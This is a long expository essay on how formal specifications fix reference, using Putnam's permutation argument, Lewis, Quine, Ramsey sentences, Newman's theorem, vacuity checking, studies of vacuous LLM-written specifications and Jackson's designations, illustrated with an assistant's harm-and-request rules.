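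Thoralf Skolem pointed out in 1922 that the theorem has a surprising consequence for set theory. The usual axioms imply that the real numbers cannot be paired off with the natural numbers. Yet if the axioms have a model, they have one whose objects can be paired off with the natural numbers. The philosopher Hilary Putnam explains in *Models and Reality* (1980) why this is not a contradiction. The sentence "there is no such pairing" is true in the small model because the pairing exists only outside it. Putnam took this as evidence that axioms do not capture what people mean by "set".

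One could switch to second-order logic, where the quantifiers cover all properties and Dedekind's proof works. Putnam replied that the rules for using second-order formulas do not guarantee that "every property" covers all properties, because the same rules hold in Henkin's general models, where the phrase can cover only some. Anyone who relies on the full reading has to explain what makes it the correct one.

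### The same truths about different things

The permutation argument needs no infinite models. Take two persons, Ann and Ben, and two acts, sending a soup recipe and sending a poison recipe. Ann requests the soup recipe, sending the poison recipe would harm Ben, and the company allows only the soup recipe. The assistant rules are true. Now swap Ann with Ben and the soup recipe with the poison recipe throughout:

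| Expression | Intended reading | Permuted reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Ann" | Ann | Ben |
| "Ben" | Ben | Ann |
| "Soup" | sending the soup recipe | sending the poison recipe |
| "Poison" | sending the poison recipe | sending the soup recipe |
| Requests holds between | Ann and the soup recipe | Ben and the poison recipe |
| Harms holds between | the poison recipe and Ben | the soup recipe and Ann |
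| Allowed applies to | the soup recipe | the poison recipe |

"Ann requests Soup" is true under both readings. Under the permuted reading, "Ann" refers to Ben, "Soup" to the poison recipe, and "Requests" to a relation that holds between exactly those two. An assistant that acted on this reading would send the poison recipe and refuse to send the soup recipe, even though every sentence of its specification would still be true.

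The construction works for any interpretation:

1. Choose a permutation, which assigns each object a partner so that every object is the partner of exactly one.
2. Let each name stand for the partner of the object it used to stand for.
3. Let each relation hold among the partners of the objects among which it used to hold.
4. Simple sentences such as "Ann requests Soup" then keep their truth values. So do sentences built from them with "not" and "if … then". Sentences with "every" and "some" keep theirs too, because the partners taken together are the same objects as before.

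Adding more true sentences to the specification does not fix what its terms refer to. If the company adds "Soup is edible", the permuted reading also reinterprets "edible" so that it applies to the poison recipe. Every sentence would still be true under the permuted reading even if the specification contained every truth that can be stated in its language. Putnam described a version in which "cat" refers to dogs and "dog" to cats, and other terms are reinterpreted so that every sentence keeps its truth value.

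### Putnam's argument

The permutation argument concerns reference alone, since the sentences that were true stay true. Putnam had a further target, a view he called metaphysical realism. On this view, a scientific theory might be ideal by every standard that people could apply and still be false, because the world might differ from it in ways that nobody could detect. His argument against it goes roughly as follows:

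1. Take an ideal theory. It is consistent, and all its predictions about observable things are correct.
2. By the completeness theorem, a consistent first-order theory has a model.
3. The theory has a name for each observable thing. One can therefore replace the corresponding objects in the model with the observable things themselves. Words such as "red" and "touches" then apply to the right observable things.
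4. Under this interpretation, the theory fits all observations (Putnam's "operational constraints") and all its sentences are true (his "theoretical constraints").
5. Nothing except these constraints could make an interpretation the intended one, unless the mind has some mysterious power to grasp things directly.
6. So this interpretation is an intended one, and the theory is true under it. An ideal theory can't be false.

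The philosopher David Lewis rejected Putnam's conclusion and thought the mathematics was less important than Putnam suggested. In *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), he pointed out that a consistent theory has a model by definition if "consistent" means satisfiable, and that one can copy the model's structure onto any collection with enough objects, as Newman had noticed in 1928. Lewis compared the idea that we intend our terms to refer to whatever makes our theory true with a joke about a philosopher who dismisses every counterexample as a misunderstanding, because he intended his theory to have none.

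The argument depends mostly on premise 5. An obvious objection to this premise is that "Ann" refers to Ann, and not to Ben, because of some causal connection between Ann and people's use of her name. Putnam answered that a causal account of reference is "just adding more theory". One can add the sentence "a name refers to the person who causes its use" to the specification and then permute again. Under the new reading, "causes" stands for a relation that connects Ben with the name "Ann", so the added sentence is true while "Ann" still stands for Ben. The sentence would make "Ann" refer to Ann only if "causes" were, in Putnam's phrase, "already glued to one definite relation with metaphysical glue".

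Putnam blamed the picture in which people first learn everything about how to use a language and then have to find an interpretation for it, rather than concluding that "cat" might refer to dogs. "Either the use already fixes the 'interpretation' or nothing can," he wrote. In his alternative, understanding a sentence means having mastered ways of verifying it, and a speaker who has done so can simply observe that the model with cats and dogs exchanged is not the intended one. He later wrote in *The Model-Theoretic Argument and the Search for Common Sense Realism* that the argument had not been mistaken, but that one had to reject some of its assumptions, which his critics had never questioned either.

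### Meeting a condition and making a sentence true

Lewis replies to "just more theory" that Putnam confuses a constraint with a description of it. If reference requires a causal connection, an interpretation has to match the actual causal connections, not just make the sentence describing them true. Similarly, a driver who was doing 80 under a speed limit of 50 still broke the limit, even if "50" can be reinterpreted to make "the car was doing less than 50" true. In the permuted reading, the sentence about causes is true, but Ben has not in fact caused anyone to use the name "Ann".

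Putnam can ask what makes this constraint the one that governs our words. If the answer is that we intend it to, that intention also has content that needs interpreting. Lewis agreed that this objection would succeed if reference depended entirely on what we say and think, but he denied that it does. He also granted that a sceptic can always win the debate by asking what the words in each new answer refer to. The answer may still be correct, and its words may refer determinately because of the constraint it describes.

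The logical part of this reply seems right. A reading can make a sentence about causes true without giving the terms the right causal relations to what they refer to. But the same reply could defend any constraint, so it takes a separate argument to show which constraint actually fixes what the terms refer to.

### Natural kinds as referents

Lewis proposed that some things and classes are better suited to be referents than others, and he called the better candidates more eligible. The class of all silver things is more eligible than a collection containing the coffee in his cup, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe, because silver things share a real similarity. He ranked mass, charge and the other fundamental properties of physics highest. Cats and pencils rank lower because defining them in terms of physics takes a long chain of definitions, and arbitrary collections rank lower still. On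 his account, the correct interpretation is the one that best balances choosing eligible referents with making people's beliefs true.

Eligibility deals well with permutations. Suppose an interpretation pairs each cat with a dog and swaps them. "Cat" then refers to dogs, which are still an eligible referent. But "heavier than" would have to hold between two animals whenever the first one's partner is heavier than the second's. That relation corresponds to no real difference between the animals themselves, so the interpretation as a whole is much less eligible.

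Putnam called Lewis's talk of elite classes "spooky" and "medieval-sounding". Lewis answered that sounding medieval was no objection, and that physicists claim to discover which properties are elite. He repeated his earlier reply to the charge that "eligible" is just another word one could reinterpret. He said that referents have to be eligible, which is a different requirement from making a theory of eligibility true.

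Eligibility does little to decide among close candidates, which is a harder problem for anyone writing a specification. It may explain why "harm" does not refer to soup recipes. It helps much less in deciding whether the term covers insults, lost income or small risks of injury, since each version of harm seems about equally far from fundamental properties such as mass and charge. Lewis expected some moderate indeterminacy of this kind and thought a sensible realist should accept it.

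### Causal theories

According to the causal theories that Saul Kripke and Putnam himself had developed, speakers can use a name successfully without knowing a description that fits only its bearer. Someone introduces the name for a person or a substance, and later speakers use it intending to keep the same reference. Putnam pointed out that these theories assume that the person who introduces the name can already single something out, so they explain how reference passes from one speaker to another but not how it begins.

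Other versions also try to explain the beginning. Gareth Evans proposed that a name refers to the dominant source of the beliefs that people express with it. Putnam objected that the dominant source of our beliefs about electrons may well be textbooks, and noted that Evans dealt with such cases by restricting which causal chains count. Michael Devitt argued that causal connections fix reference whether or not anybody has a theory of them. Lewis adopted the general point that a constraint can operate even if nobody has a theory of it, but looked for a different constraint. If Devitt is right, premise 5 of Putnam's argument is false, and no mysterious mental powers are needed to fix reference.

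Causal theories are most plausible for names like "Ann", since people have met her. "Harms" is more difficult because the company wants the term to cover acts that nobody has yet performed, and a future injury has not caused anyone to use the word. The theory would have to start from past harms and extend the term to whatever is relevantly similar. But past harms resemble one another in many ways, and something has to determine which similarity counts. Lewis's eligibility could do this, and so could people's practice of correcting one another's use of the word. Lewis thought that causal accounts often worked but not always, and he preferred to treat causal connections as part of the descriptions that people associate with their words.

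### Does the argument undermine itself?

Anyone stating the permutation argument has to contrast a reading on which "cat" refers to cats with one on which it refers to dogs. If the argument shows that no word refers determinately, then the words "cats", "dogs" and "refers" in that statement don't either, and it is unclear what the argument has shown. Putnam raised the question of applying his argument to the language he was stating it in, but left the sentence unfinished.

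The usual defence against the charge of self-refutation is that Putnam adopted the realist's picture of words, objects and interpretations only to show that it leads to an absurd conclusion, radical indeterminacy. PhilPapers' *The Model-Theoretic Argument* explains that he did not accept this conclusion himself. The charge is therefore much weaker against him than against someone who accepts it.

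This argument has more force against Putnam's alternatives. Lewis asked why Putnam thought a mysterious power of grasping objects would help the realist, when "grasps" can be reinterpreted as easily as "causes". A critic could likewise treat Putnam's own account of use and verification as more theory and reinterpret "verify". Putnam would reply that people verify sentences and do not merely have a theory about doing so. This reply is good, but it relies on the same kind of distinction that Devitt drew between causes and a theory of causes, and that Lewis drew between any constraint and its description.

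In *Putnam's Paradox*, van Fraassen (1997) tries to resolve the paradox by appealing to the users of a language rather than to Lewis's division of classes into natural and arbitrary ones. An English speaker who wonders whether "cat" refers to cats has to use the word to ask the question, so the speaker never has a fully uninterpreted language and a set of candidate interpretations to choose from. Someone who writes a specification is sometimes in almost exactly that position, because the program that receives the formulas has no practice of using "Harms" unless someone has given it one.

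### Quine's rabbits

Quine had argued in *Word and Object* (1960), with a less extravagant example, that the evidence leaves open what a word refers to. He imagined a linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might refer to rabbits, to undetached parts of rabbits, or to brief stages of rabbits' lives. Pointing doesn't help, because whoever points at a rabbit also points at its parts and its current stage. Asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one doesn't settle the question either, because the linguist first has to translate "the same as", and can keep any of the rival translations of "gavagai" by adjusting the translation of that phrase. Quine called this the inscrutability of reference. His later proxy functions, which replace every object with another and adjust the predicates to match, closely resemble Putnam's permutations.

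Quine accepted that reference is inscrutable and held that one can ask what a word refers to only relative to some translation into another language. Putnam thought that indeterminacy on this scale was absurd and that some assumption leading to it had to be rejected. Lewis's remedy works less well for Quine's cases than for permutations because, as Lewis admitted, rabbit stages seem hardly less eligible as referents than rabbits.

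Quine's alternatives are often harmless in practice. A gamekeeper can count the rabbits in a field without settling whether "rabbit" refers to animals or to their current stages, provided that the method of counting is the same. The permuted assistant rules are not harmless, because a program that treats the poison recipe as allowed will do something that the company can observe and will regret. The terms of a specification need to be tied to the world closely enough to separate readings that lead to different behaviour.

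### What has to come from outside

Lewis and Putnam disagreed about realism and about what fixes reference, but both thought that the truth of a theory is not enough to fix reference. Lewis called the view that it is enough "global descriptivism" and thought Putnam's argument refuted it. Lewis held that reference also depends on how eligible the referents are, and Putnam held that it depends on how speakers use their language. A causal theorist would add the history that connects words with things. On any of these views, if the terms of a specification have a fixed reference, something besides the truth of its axioms helped to fix it.

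Descriptions can still extend reference from some terms to others. Lewis imagined a detective who supposes that one couple committed a series of murders and names them Jack the Ripper and Jill the Slasher. The other words in the detective's theory already refer to things, so if exactly one couple fits the theory, both names refer. The company can do the same with Allowed. If it adds the rule that every harmless act is allowed, and can reliably tell which acts harm a person, the axioms determine which acts are allowed. To fix what Harms refers to in this way, the company needs another term, such as "injury" or "loss", that is already connected to what happens to people.

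## How little a consistent specification says while its terms are free

Suppose the company announces that its assistant meets the assistant rules, but has not yet given any meaning to Harms, Requests or Allowed. The announcement can then mean only that some relations among persons and acts fit the rules. Such relations exist wherever there is at least one person and at least one act, so customers learn almost nothing from the announcement.

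### Ramsey sentences

In 1929 the philosopher Frank Ramsey described a way to write down a claim of this sort. One replaces each primitive term with a variable and puts "there are relations such that" in front. For the assistant rules, the result is

∃H∃R∃A[∀a∀x(H(a,x) → ¬A(a)) ∧ ∀a∀x(R(x,a) → A(a)) ∧ ∃a∃x R(x,a)].

Philosophers call this the Ramsey sentence of the rules. It keeps the structure of the rules but replaces the words "harms", "requests" and "allowed" with the variables H, R and A. The quantifiers over these variables are second-order, and under the full semantics any set of pairs counts as a relation, however arbitrary.

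This Ramsey sentence is true exactly when there is at least one person and at least one act. If there are, all three rules are true when R holds only between one such person and one such act, A applies to that act alone, and H applies to nothing. Conversely, rule 3 can't be true without a person and an act. The assistant could therefore keep sending out poison recipes and still "meet" its specification in this sense. If the company has also left open what counts as a person or an act, any two objects, such as a teaspoon and a stone, are enough to make the sentence true.

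### Newman's theorem

Bertrand Russell argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that science can tell us only about the structure of the unobserved world. The mathematician Max Newman objected in a review the next year that any collection of things has any structure we like, provided there are enough of them. Ketland (2004), in *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification*, states the result behind the objection. Take any model M and any collection X with at least as many members as M has objects. Then one can define relations on X so that part of X has exactly the structure of M. The proof is short:

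1. Since X is large enough, one can pair each object d of M with its own member φ(d) of X.
2. For each relation in M, define a relation on X that holds among φ(d₁), …, φ(dₙ) exactly when the original holds among d₁, …, dₙ.
3. The paired members of X, with these new relations, are now a copy of M, and every sentence of the specification has the same truth value in both.

The permutation argument uses the same construction, except that it takes the partners from the original collection.

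If X has more members than M, the unpaired members stand in none of the new relations, which can make an axiom false. For example, "every act is requested by somebody" may be true in M but false in X, because X contains extra acts that nobody "requests". When the two collections are the same size, every member is paired, and all axioms true in M are true in X. The assistant rules hold in X even when it is larger, because extra persons who request nothing and extra acts that are neither requested nor allowed break none of them.

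Ketland gives the example of a physicist who proposes that the instants of time, ordered by "before", have the structure of the real numbers. If we replace "instant" and "before" with variables, we get the claim that some things stand in some relation with that structure. This is true if there are at least as many things as real numbers, whether or not time has that structure.

### Grounding two of the three terms

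A specification gains content when some of its terms are grounded and only the others become variables. Suppose the company has settled what counts as a harm and what counts as a request, but not which acts are allowed. The Ramsey sentence then has only one variable:

∃A[∀a∀x(Harms(a,x) → ¬A(a)) ∧ ∀a∀x(Requests(x,a) → A(a)) ∧ ∃a∃x Requests(x,a)].

This is equivalent to the claim that somebody requests something and no requested act harms anybody:

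∃a∃x Requests(x,a) ∧ ∀a∀x∀y(Requests(x,a) → ¬Harms(a,y)).

To prove it, suppose first that some A makes the three rules true. Then somebody requests something, by rule 3, and rules 1 and 2 together imply, as before, that no requested act harms anybody.

Now suppose that somebody requests something and no requested act harms anybody. Let A apply to exactly the requested acts. Then rule 2 is true by this choice of A, and rule 3 is true by assumption. Rule 1 is also true, because nobody requests an act that harms a person, so no such act has A.

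The rules now make a claim about actual people, which may be false, and the company hasn't had to decide anything about Allowed to get this far. We can work out in the same way what the rules amount to when other terms are grounded:

| Grounded terms | What the rules amount to |
|---|---|
| none | There is at least one person and at least one act. |
| Requests | Somebody requests something. |
| Allowed | There is at least one person, and at least one act is allowed. |
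| Harms | There is at least one person, and at least one act harms nobody. |
| Requests, Allowed | Somebody requests something, and every requested act is allowed. |
| Harms, Allowed | There is at least one person, at least one act is allowed, and no allowed act harms anybody. |
| Harms, Requests | Somebody requests something, and no requested act harms anybody. |
| all three | All three rules, as the company meant them. |

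With only the two easiest terms grounded, Requests and Allowed, the company can test whether it keeps its promise to customers. Rule 1, which is supposed to protect people, adds nothing until somebody grounds Harms, the hardest term. One can always make rule 1 true by letting Harms hold of nothing, so deleting the rule would not change any row of the table where Harms is ungrounded.

Replacing a term with a variable loses no information about the terms that stay grounded. Ketland proves that a theory and its Ramsey sentence have the same provable consequences in the remaining vocabulary. So anything the assistant rules imply about harms and requests alone also follows from the Ramsey sentence that keeps those two terms.

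### What a theory adds to its observations

Philosophers of science have argued about partial grounding for decades, because theories in physics contain terms for things nobody can observe. In 1989 John Worrall pointed out that nineteenth-century physicists stopped thinking of light as a vibration in a solid ether and came to think of it as an electromagnetic field, but kept much of the mathematical structure. He proposed believing successful theories' claims about structure and suspending judgement about the rest, a position called structural realism. One way to make "structure" precise is to keep a theory's observational terms, such as "magnet" and "pointer", and replace its theoretical terms, such as "electron", with variables.

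William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman argued in 1985 that if a theory's theoretical terms are left free, almost nothing remains of the theory except its observational consequences. If the theory is consistent and all those consequences are true, they wrote, its Ramsey sentence follows from set theory alone, provided the right number of objects exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007), they concluded that on such a view "only cardinality questions are open to discovery".

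Ketland shows that this is very nearly right. The exception is a theory whose observational consequences are all true but which does not fit the observable facts as a whole. In his example, the natural numbers serve as the observable things. A certain theory of truth proves that each of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on lacks a particular property, but also proves that some number has it. The theory is consistent, and everything it proves in purely arithmetical terms is true. But all its models contain extra "numbers", so it can't be true of the natural numbers alone.

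A theory's Ramsey sentence is true if and only if the theory has a model whose observable part has the same structure as the observable part of the world, and which contains as many theoretical objects as the world does. The proof again copies relations from a model onto the world, this time matching observable objects with observable objects and theoretical objects with theoretical objects.

In the assistant rules, Allowed applies to the same acts as Harms and Requests, so there are no separate theoretical objects to count. With Harms and Requests grounded, the Ramsey sentence is true exactly when the rules have a model that contains the actual persons, acts, harms and requests. A Ramsey sentence that keeps the observational terms implies that the theory fits the observations. In a blog post, *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013), Ketland calls it a mistake to summarise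 Newman's objection, as people sometimes do, as showing that a Ramsey sentence states only how many things there are.

Several philosophers have tried to avoid the objection by limiting which terms become variables. Pierre Cruse pointed out, as did Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi, that some terms, such as "extended", apply to both observable and unobservable things. If such a mixed term keeps its ordinary meaning, the Ramsey sentence also makes a claim about which unobservable things are extended, so choosing convenient relations isn't enough to make it true. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, Demopoulos answered in 2011 that the sentence's content is still only observational, plus a claim about the number of objects.

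I think the reply is more useful for specifications than for the dispute about realism. "Injures" is a mixed term of this sort. A company can teach its staff the word from past accidents, and they can then apply it to acts nobody has performed yet. If the rules use "injures" with that meaning, they restrict future acts as well as recorded ones. But here the staff's understanding gives another term its meaning, so the example does not show that a term left open has more content than Newman thought.

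Melia and Saatsi also suggested restricting the variables to natural or causally significant relations, much as Lewis preferred eligible referents. An arbitrary set of pairs would then no longer count, so the Ramsey sentence would be harder to satisfy. Demopoulos objected that theories also make significant claims about relations that are not natural, and that we can understand what a theory claims without believing in natural relations. The term "allowed" illustrates his first point. A company may permit soup recipes, tax advice and limericks for commercial reasons, though they have nothing in common except being on its list. Restricting "allowed" to natural properties would exclude the list the company intends.

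### Rules that are true because nothing happens

Without rule 3, that some person requests some act, the Ramsey sentence with no grounded terms is true in every world, even an empty one, because all three terms can apply to nothing. Grounding Harms and Requests helps only a little, because rules 1 and 2 then amount to the claim that no requested act harms anybody, which is true of an assistant that nobody has ever used. Logicians call a rule vacuously satisfied when it is true only because the situation it covers never arises.

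Rule 3 prevents this for rule 2 but not for rule 1. The model that proved the rules consistent contains one person and one harmless act, so rule 1, which is about harmful acts, never applies in it. Adding the sentence "some act harms some person" and searching again gives a better test. There is now no model with one person and one act, because the requested act would have to be the harmful one. There is a model with two acts. The person requests the first, which is harmless and allowed, and the second is harmful and forbidden. The search shows that rules 1 and 2 can both apply in the same model, and it can be run without knowing what a harm is.

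Hardware engineers have a more general method. They use model checkers, programs that determine whether every possible behaviour of a design satisfies a formula. A typical formula is "whenever a component sends a request, it eventually gets a grant". The checker will report success even if a wiring mistake prevents the component from ever sending a request. To detect this, engineers replace part of the formula and check again. Replacing "it eventually gets a grant" with something false turns the formula into "no component ever sends a request". If the design satisfies this version too, it passed the original check because no requests are ever sent.

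*A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*, by Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues, defines when a system satisfies a formula vacuously. Suppose a system satisfies a formula φ, and a new variable x replaces ψ, a part of φ. If the system satisfies the resulting formula for every value of x, then ψ does not affect whether the system satisfies φ. The system satisfies φ vacuously if φ has at least one such part. When ψ occurs only once, it is enough to check the value of x that makes the formula hardest to satisfy.

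Rule 1 can be vacuous in two ways. Replacing "not allowed" with something false turns it into "no act harms anybody". In a world where that is true, rule 1 holds whatever the company forbids. Replacing "harms" with something true turns it into "no act is allowed". An assistant that refuses everything satisfies this version, and so satisfies rule 1 without considering harm. The other two rules exclude such an assistant, because somebody requests something and the company has to allow it.

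### Vacuity without a system

Checking any of these substitutions requires a particular system or world. Fisman and colleagues extended the idea to specifications that engineers write before any system exists. They call a formula inherently vacuous if replacing one of its parts with a variable that may take any value gives an equivalent formula. Their example has two clauses: whenever the device is busy, a grant eventually follows, and whenever it is not busy, a grant eventually follows. Together they mean that a grant always eventually follows, so "busy" plays no role. If a company replaced rule 1 with "no requested act that harms a person is allowed" and "no unrequested act that harms a person is allowed", the word "requested" would likewise play no role.

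One could also call a formula inherently vacuous if every system that satisfies it does so vacuously. This definition seems weaker, because the part of the formula that doesn't matter might differ from system to system. Fisman and colleagues prove that the two definitions are equivalent. If, for each part of a formula, there is a system that satisfies the formula and in which that part matters, these systems can be combined into one that can start as any of them. The combined system satisfies the formula, and every part matters in it, so it does not satisfy the formula vacuously.

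The proof requires systems with more than one possible behaviour. In a system with only one, "p or q" is always satisfied vacuously, because at least one of p and q is true and the other makes no difference. But "p or q" is not equivalent to p alone or to q alone.

A part ψ is idle if no behaviour satisfies the original formula but violates the version with x in place of ψ. A solver can check this as an ordinary satisfiability problem, so detecting inherent vacuity takes no more than polynomial memory, as does checking consistency for these formulas. The assistant rules pass the corresponding test, because replacing any single occurrence of Harms, Requests or Allowed with the value that makes the rules hardest to satisfy either makes them inconsistent or excludes some model of the original rules.

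Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa reported in 1997 that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs on a new hardware design. They added that vacuous passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the description of the environment. The 20% figure reflects one group's experience with industrial hardware and is not a general rate. Ben-David and Kupferman were later more cautious, writing in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results* that users often find vacuity results highly informative but in other cases consider them meaningless.

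### Specifications written by language models

Researchers now use language models to write specifications as well as code, and several groups measured the results in 2026. Mali and Karfa (2026), in *LLM Assisted Verification Assertion Generation*, examined formulas that two such tools had written for two hardware designs. By their count, between 22% (39 of 180) and 33% (75 of 224) of the formulas were vacuous. The main cause was that the tools used signal names that did not exist in the hardware, so the "if" part of a formula might never become true. The vacuous formulas also raised the coverage scores that engineers use to judge whether they have tested enough.

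Other specifications are vacuous because they contain no requirement. *Path2Spec* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reran SpecGen, a tool that writes specifications for Java programs, and counted the verified specifications that had no postcondition (a condition the output must meet) or only the postcondition "true". The share was 25% to 33% with GPT-3.5-turbo and 13% to 19% with DeepSeek-R1. Newer models can produce empty specifications too. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce a published method that works in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs written for a standard set of coding tasks, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition.

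The high acceptance rate could not show that the programs did what the user had asked for, but this doesn't mean that 94.7% of them were wrong. The examples in the prompt had no postconditions either, and the verifier had still proved other properties, such as termination.

A trivial requirement can also be hidden in a definition. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) and *Lean-GAP* (2026) describe statements written for the proof assistant Lean that looked reasonable but had little or no content. *Lean-GAP*, a collection of formalised algebra problems, lists 14 cases in which a model defined the central concept of a problem as "true", which made every theorem about that concept easy to prove. A company would do the same if it defined "safe" to include every act and then proved its assistant safe.

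*Beyond LLM Judge* uses an undefined term to detect a different fault, contradictory assumptions. Its checker replaces a theorem's conclusion with a new symbol that has no stated meaning, then runs the old proof again. If the proof still works, it would establish any conclusion, including a false one, so the assumptions are most likely contradictory. A formal statement about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals, functions used in optics, prompted this check. A model had translated the statement back into English, and the translation was judged faithful even though the statement's assumptions contradicted one another.

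### Specifications that allow too much

A specification can avoid vacuity and still leave much undetermined. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) classifies a specification by the outputs it permits. It is strong if it permits exactly one output for every valid input, and weak if it permits more than one for some valid input. It is vacuous if there are no valid inputs, and infeasible if some valid input has no permitted output.

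Their tool shows that a specification is weak by finding a second program that also meets it but gives a different output for the same input. It shows that a specification is strong by proving that any two permitted outputs for the same input must be equal. This is close to Padoa's method, with the output replacing the term to be defined. One of their examples is a program that computes how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long. Its specification required only that the answer not be negative. The original program returned 462 for a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, but a program that always returned 0 also passed verification.

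Silva and colleagues found weak specifications in 3,323 (85%) of 3,910 verified Dafny methods from two benchmarks. Not all of these are mistakes, because an author may deliberately leave a choice open, such as letting a route planner return any of several equally short routes. The ladder's specification, however, was labelled strong in its benchmark.

Partial specifications also occur in larger software projects. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 fix real faults in existing software. Giving the model a correct formal specification raised its success rate from 85.0% to 95.1%, but having it write its own brought no improvement. *SWE-Proof* reports that 56% of the specifications the model wrote passed an audit, but also that the audit rejected 51% of those for solved tasks and 92% of those for unsolved ones, which would put the overall pass rate below half.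 Most of the faulty specifications constrained part of the required behaviour and left the rest free.

Whether a gap in a specification is a mistake depends on what it was meant to require. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sorting specification that requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The paper's benchmark contains 182 Dafny examples whose specifications do not match the English request, and the verifier accepts every one, as the benchmark's design requires.

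One method for finding mismatches between a request and its formal specification uses one language model to translate the specification into English without seeing the request, and a second to compare the translation with the request. On the Dafny examples, the average of its accuracy on matching and mismatching pairs was 93.1%, compared with 84.0% for a single model given both the request and the specification. The method relies on what the models have learned about English words such as "sort", information the formulas do not contain.

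## How engineers connect formal terms to the world

If a company wants its rules to be about actual people, someone has to write down, outside the formulas, how to recognise a request or a harm. In the 1990s Pamela Zave and the British software engineer Michael Jackson worked out a method for this. Zave recalls that they felt they could not write meaningful specifications until they understood what requirements are and what they are about.

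### Designations

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, gives the name "designation" to an informal statement that ties a formal term to the world. One of his examples is

Mother(x,y) ≈ x is the genetic mother of y.

The left side is a formal term, and the right side is a rule in ordinary language for recognising the cases it applies to. The rule is written for people, and a solver cannot use it. Jackson chose the word "genetic" because "the mother of y" would leave readers unsure about stepmothers and adoptive mothers, and "the natural mother of y" would leave them unsure about surrogate mothers. He added that even "genetic" might fail if a child could one day inherit genes from two mothers. Mitochondrial donation, which gives a child a small amount of DNA from a second woman, has since made this possible.

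Jackson accepted that every recognition rule has hard cases. A rule only has to be good enough for one system, for as long as people use that system. "b is a bird" is good enough for a children's zoo, but not for research on evolution.

Designations make it possible for observations to refute a formula. University of Washington's *Using designations*, a set of course notes, gives this one:

∀x∀y((Human(x) ∧ Mother(x,y)) → (Female(x) ∧ Human(y))).

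In words, every human mother is female and has human children. While the terms have no fixed meaning, no counterexample can refute this, because its author can always reply that "Mother" meant something else. Suppose the formula belongs to a hospital's records system, with Mother designated as above, and Female(x) means that the population register lists x as female. One trans man whom the register lists as male, and who has had a child from his own egg, makes the formula false. If Female(x) instead means that x's body has produced eggs, he is not a counterexample. The hospital has to choose one of these meanings, and after that nobody can defend the formula by replying, in Jackson's words, "Well, it all depends on what you mean by X".

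Readers who have no designations must work out what the terms mean from the formulas, as Hilbert's readers did with "point" and "between". Jackson says this goes wrong because readers start with a rough idea taken from the English word and adjust that idea whenever an assertion seems false. They don't question the assertion itself until they find a contradiction or can't stretch the word's meaning any further.

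Jackson connects this with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant, where the control panel indicated that an open valve was shut. The indicator was supposed to show "shut" exactly when the valve was shut, but it actually showed whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that moved the valve. Jackson thinks the lack of an explicit designation for "shut" made this mistake easy. A designation would at least have given the builders something to compare the wiring with.

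A solver can check the assistant rules for consistency before anyone has designated Harms. Jackson therefore goes too far in concluding that a description without an interpretation is "literally meaningless" and that requirements engineers may not postpone interpretation until the description is complete. But nobody can find out whether the rules are true of customers until someone designates Harms.

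### Definitions and assertions

Because every recognition rule has hard cases, every designated term adds some error to conclusions about the world. Jackson therefore advises designating only the few terms that people can recognise most reliably and defining the rest formally. For family relationships, "male", "female" and "parent" are enough to define "aunt", "second cousin" and all the others.

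The most familiar words are not always the best ones to designate. In an airline system, for example, it is unclear whether a cancelled flight counts as a flight, whether two flights can share one plane, or whether one flight can use two. Jackson instead designates planes, take-offs and landings, which are easy to tell apart. He then defines a trip as a take-off together with the same plane's next landing. This definition covers some of what people mean by "flight" and leaves no doubt about how many trips there were on a given day.

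A definition can look like an assertion about the world. Suppose a company designates one kind of event, the movement of widgets in or out of its warehouse, and defines the expected stock at any time as the sum of all earlier movements. If 100 widgets have come in and 30 have gone out, the expected stock is 70 by definition, and no observation can show otherwise. The actual stock needs its own designation, as the number of widgets in the building. "The actual stock equals the expected stock" is then an assertion, and it is false if a count finds only 68 because somebody has stolen two. If the company had *defined* its stock as the sum of the movements, the stolen widgets would still count as stock.

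The company with the assistant faces the same choice. If it defines a harmful act as one on its list of forbidden acts, "every harmful act is on the list" can't be false, and customers learn nothing from it. The company could instead designate Harms(a,x) as "act a causes x an injury that a doctor would treat". The same sentence would then be an assertion that someone could refute with hospital records. This designation leaves out lost savings and humiliation, but critics can see those omissions.

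### Domain knowledge, specification and requirement

Designations make it possible to reason about a machine and its surroundings together. University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, which draws on a 1997 paper by Zave and Jackson, defines the environment as the part of the real world relevant to a software project, and the machine as the computer-based device that the project will build and connect to it. Jackson then separates three descriptions:

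- The requirement, R, describes what the customer wants to be true in the environment.
- The domain knowledge, E, describes what is true of the environment whatever the machine does.
- The machine specification, S, describes how the machine must behave at its boundary with the environment, where it receives signals and sends them.

(Jackson calls S simply "the specification", which is narrower than the sense of "formal specification" used so far.) The engineer's task is to find an S such that

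E, S ⊢ R,

which means that one can derive R from E and S alone. *From Worlds to Machines*, by van Lamsweerde, calls this kind of reasoning a satisfaction argument.

Jackson's example is a lift. The customer wants the car to come to a floor when someone presses the button there. A computer can't move the car. It can only switch a motor and read sensors, so the argument needs facts about the equipment:

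- When the motor runs upwards, the car starts to rise within 0.2 seconds.
- The sensor at a floor is on while the car is between 8.25 inches below that floor and 0.25 inches above it.
- When the motor stops, a rising car travels another 8 inches and halts.

Suppose the machine specification S is to run the motor upwards and switch it off as soon as the sensor at the requested floor comes on. The sensor comes on when the car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car travels 8 more inches, so it stops a quarter of an inch too low, which passengers will hardly notice. If worn brakes let the car travel 10 inches, it will stop 1.75 inches too high. The derivation is still valid and the program still meets S, but one of the statements in E is false.

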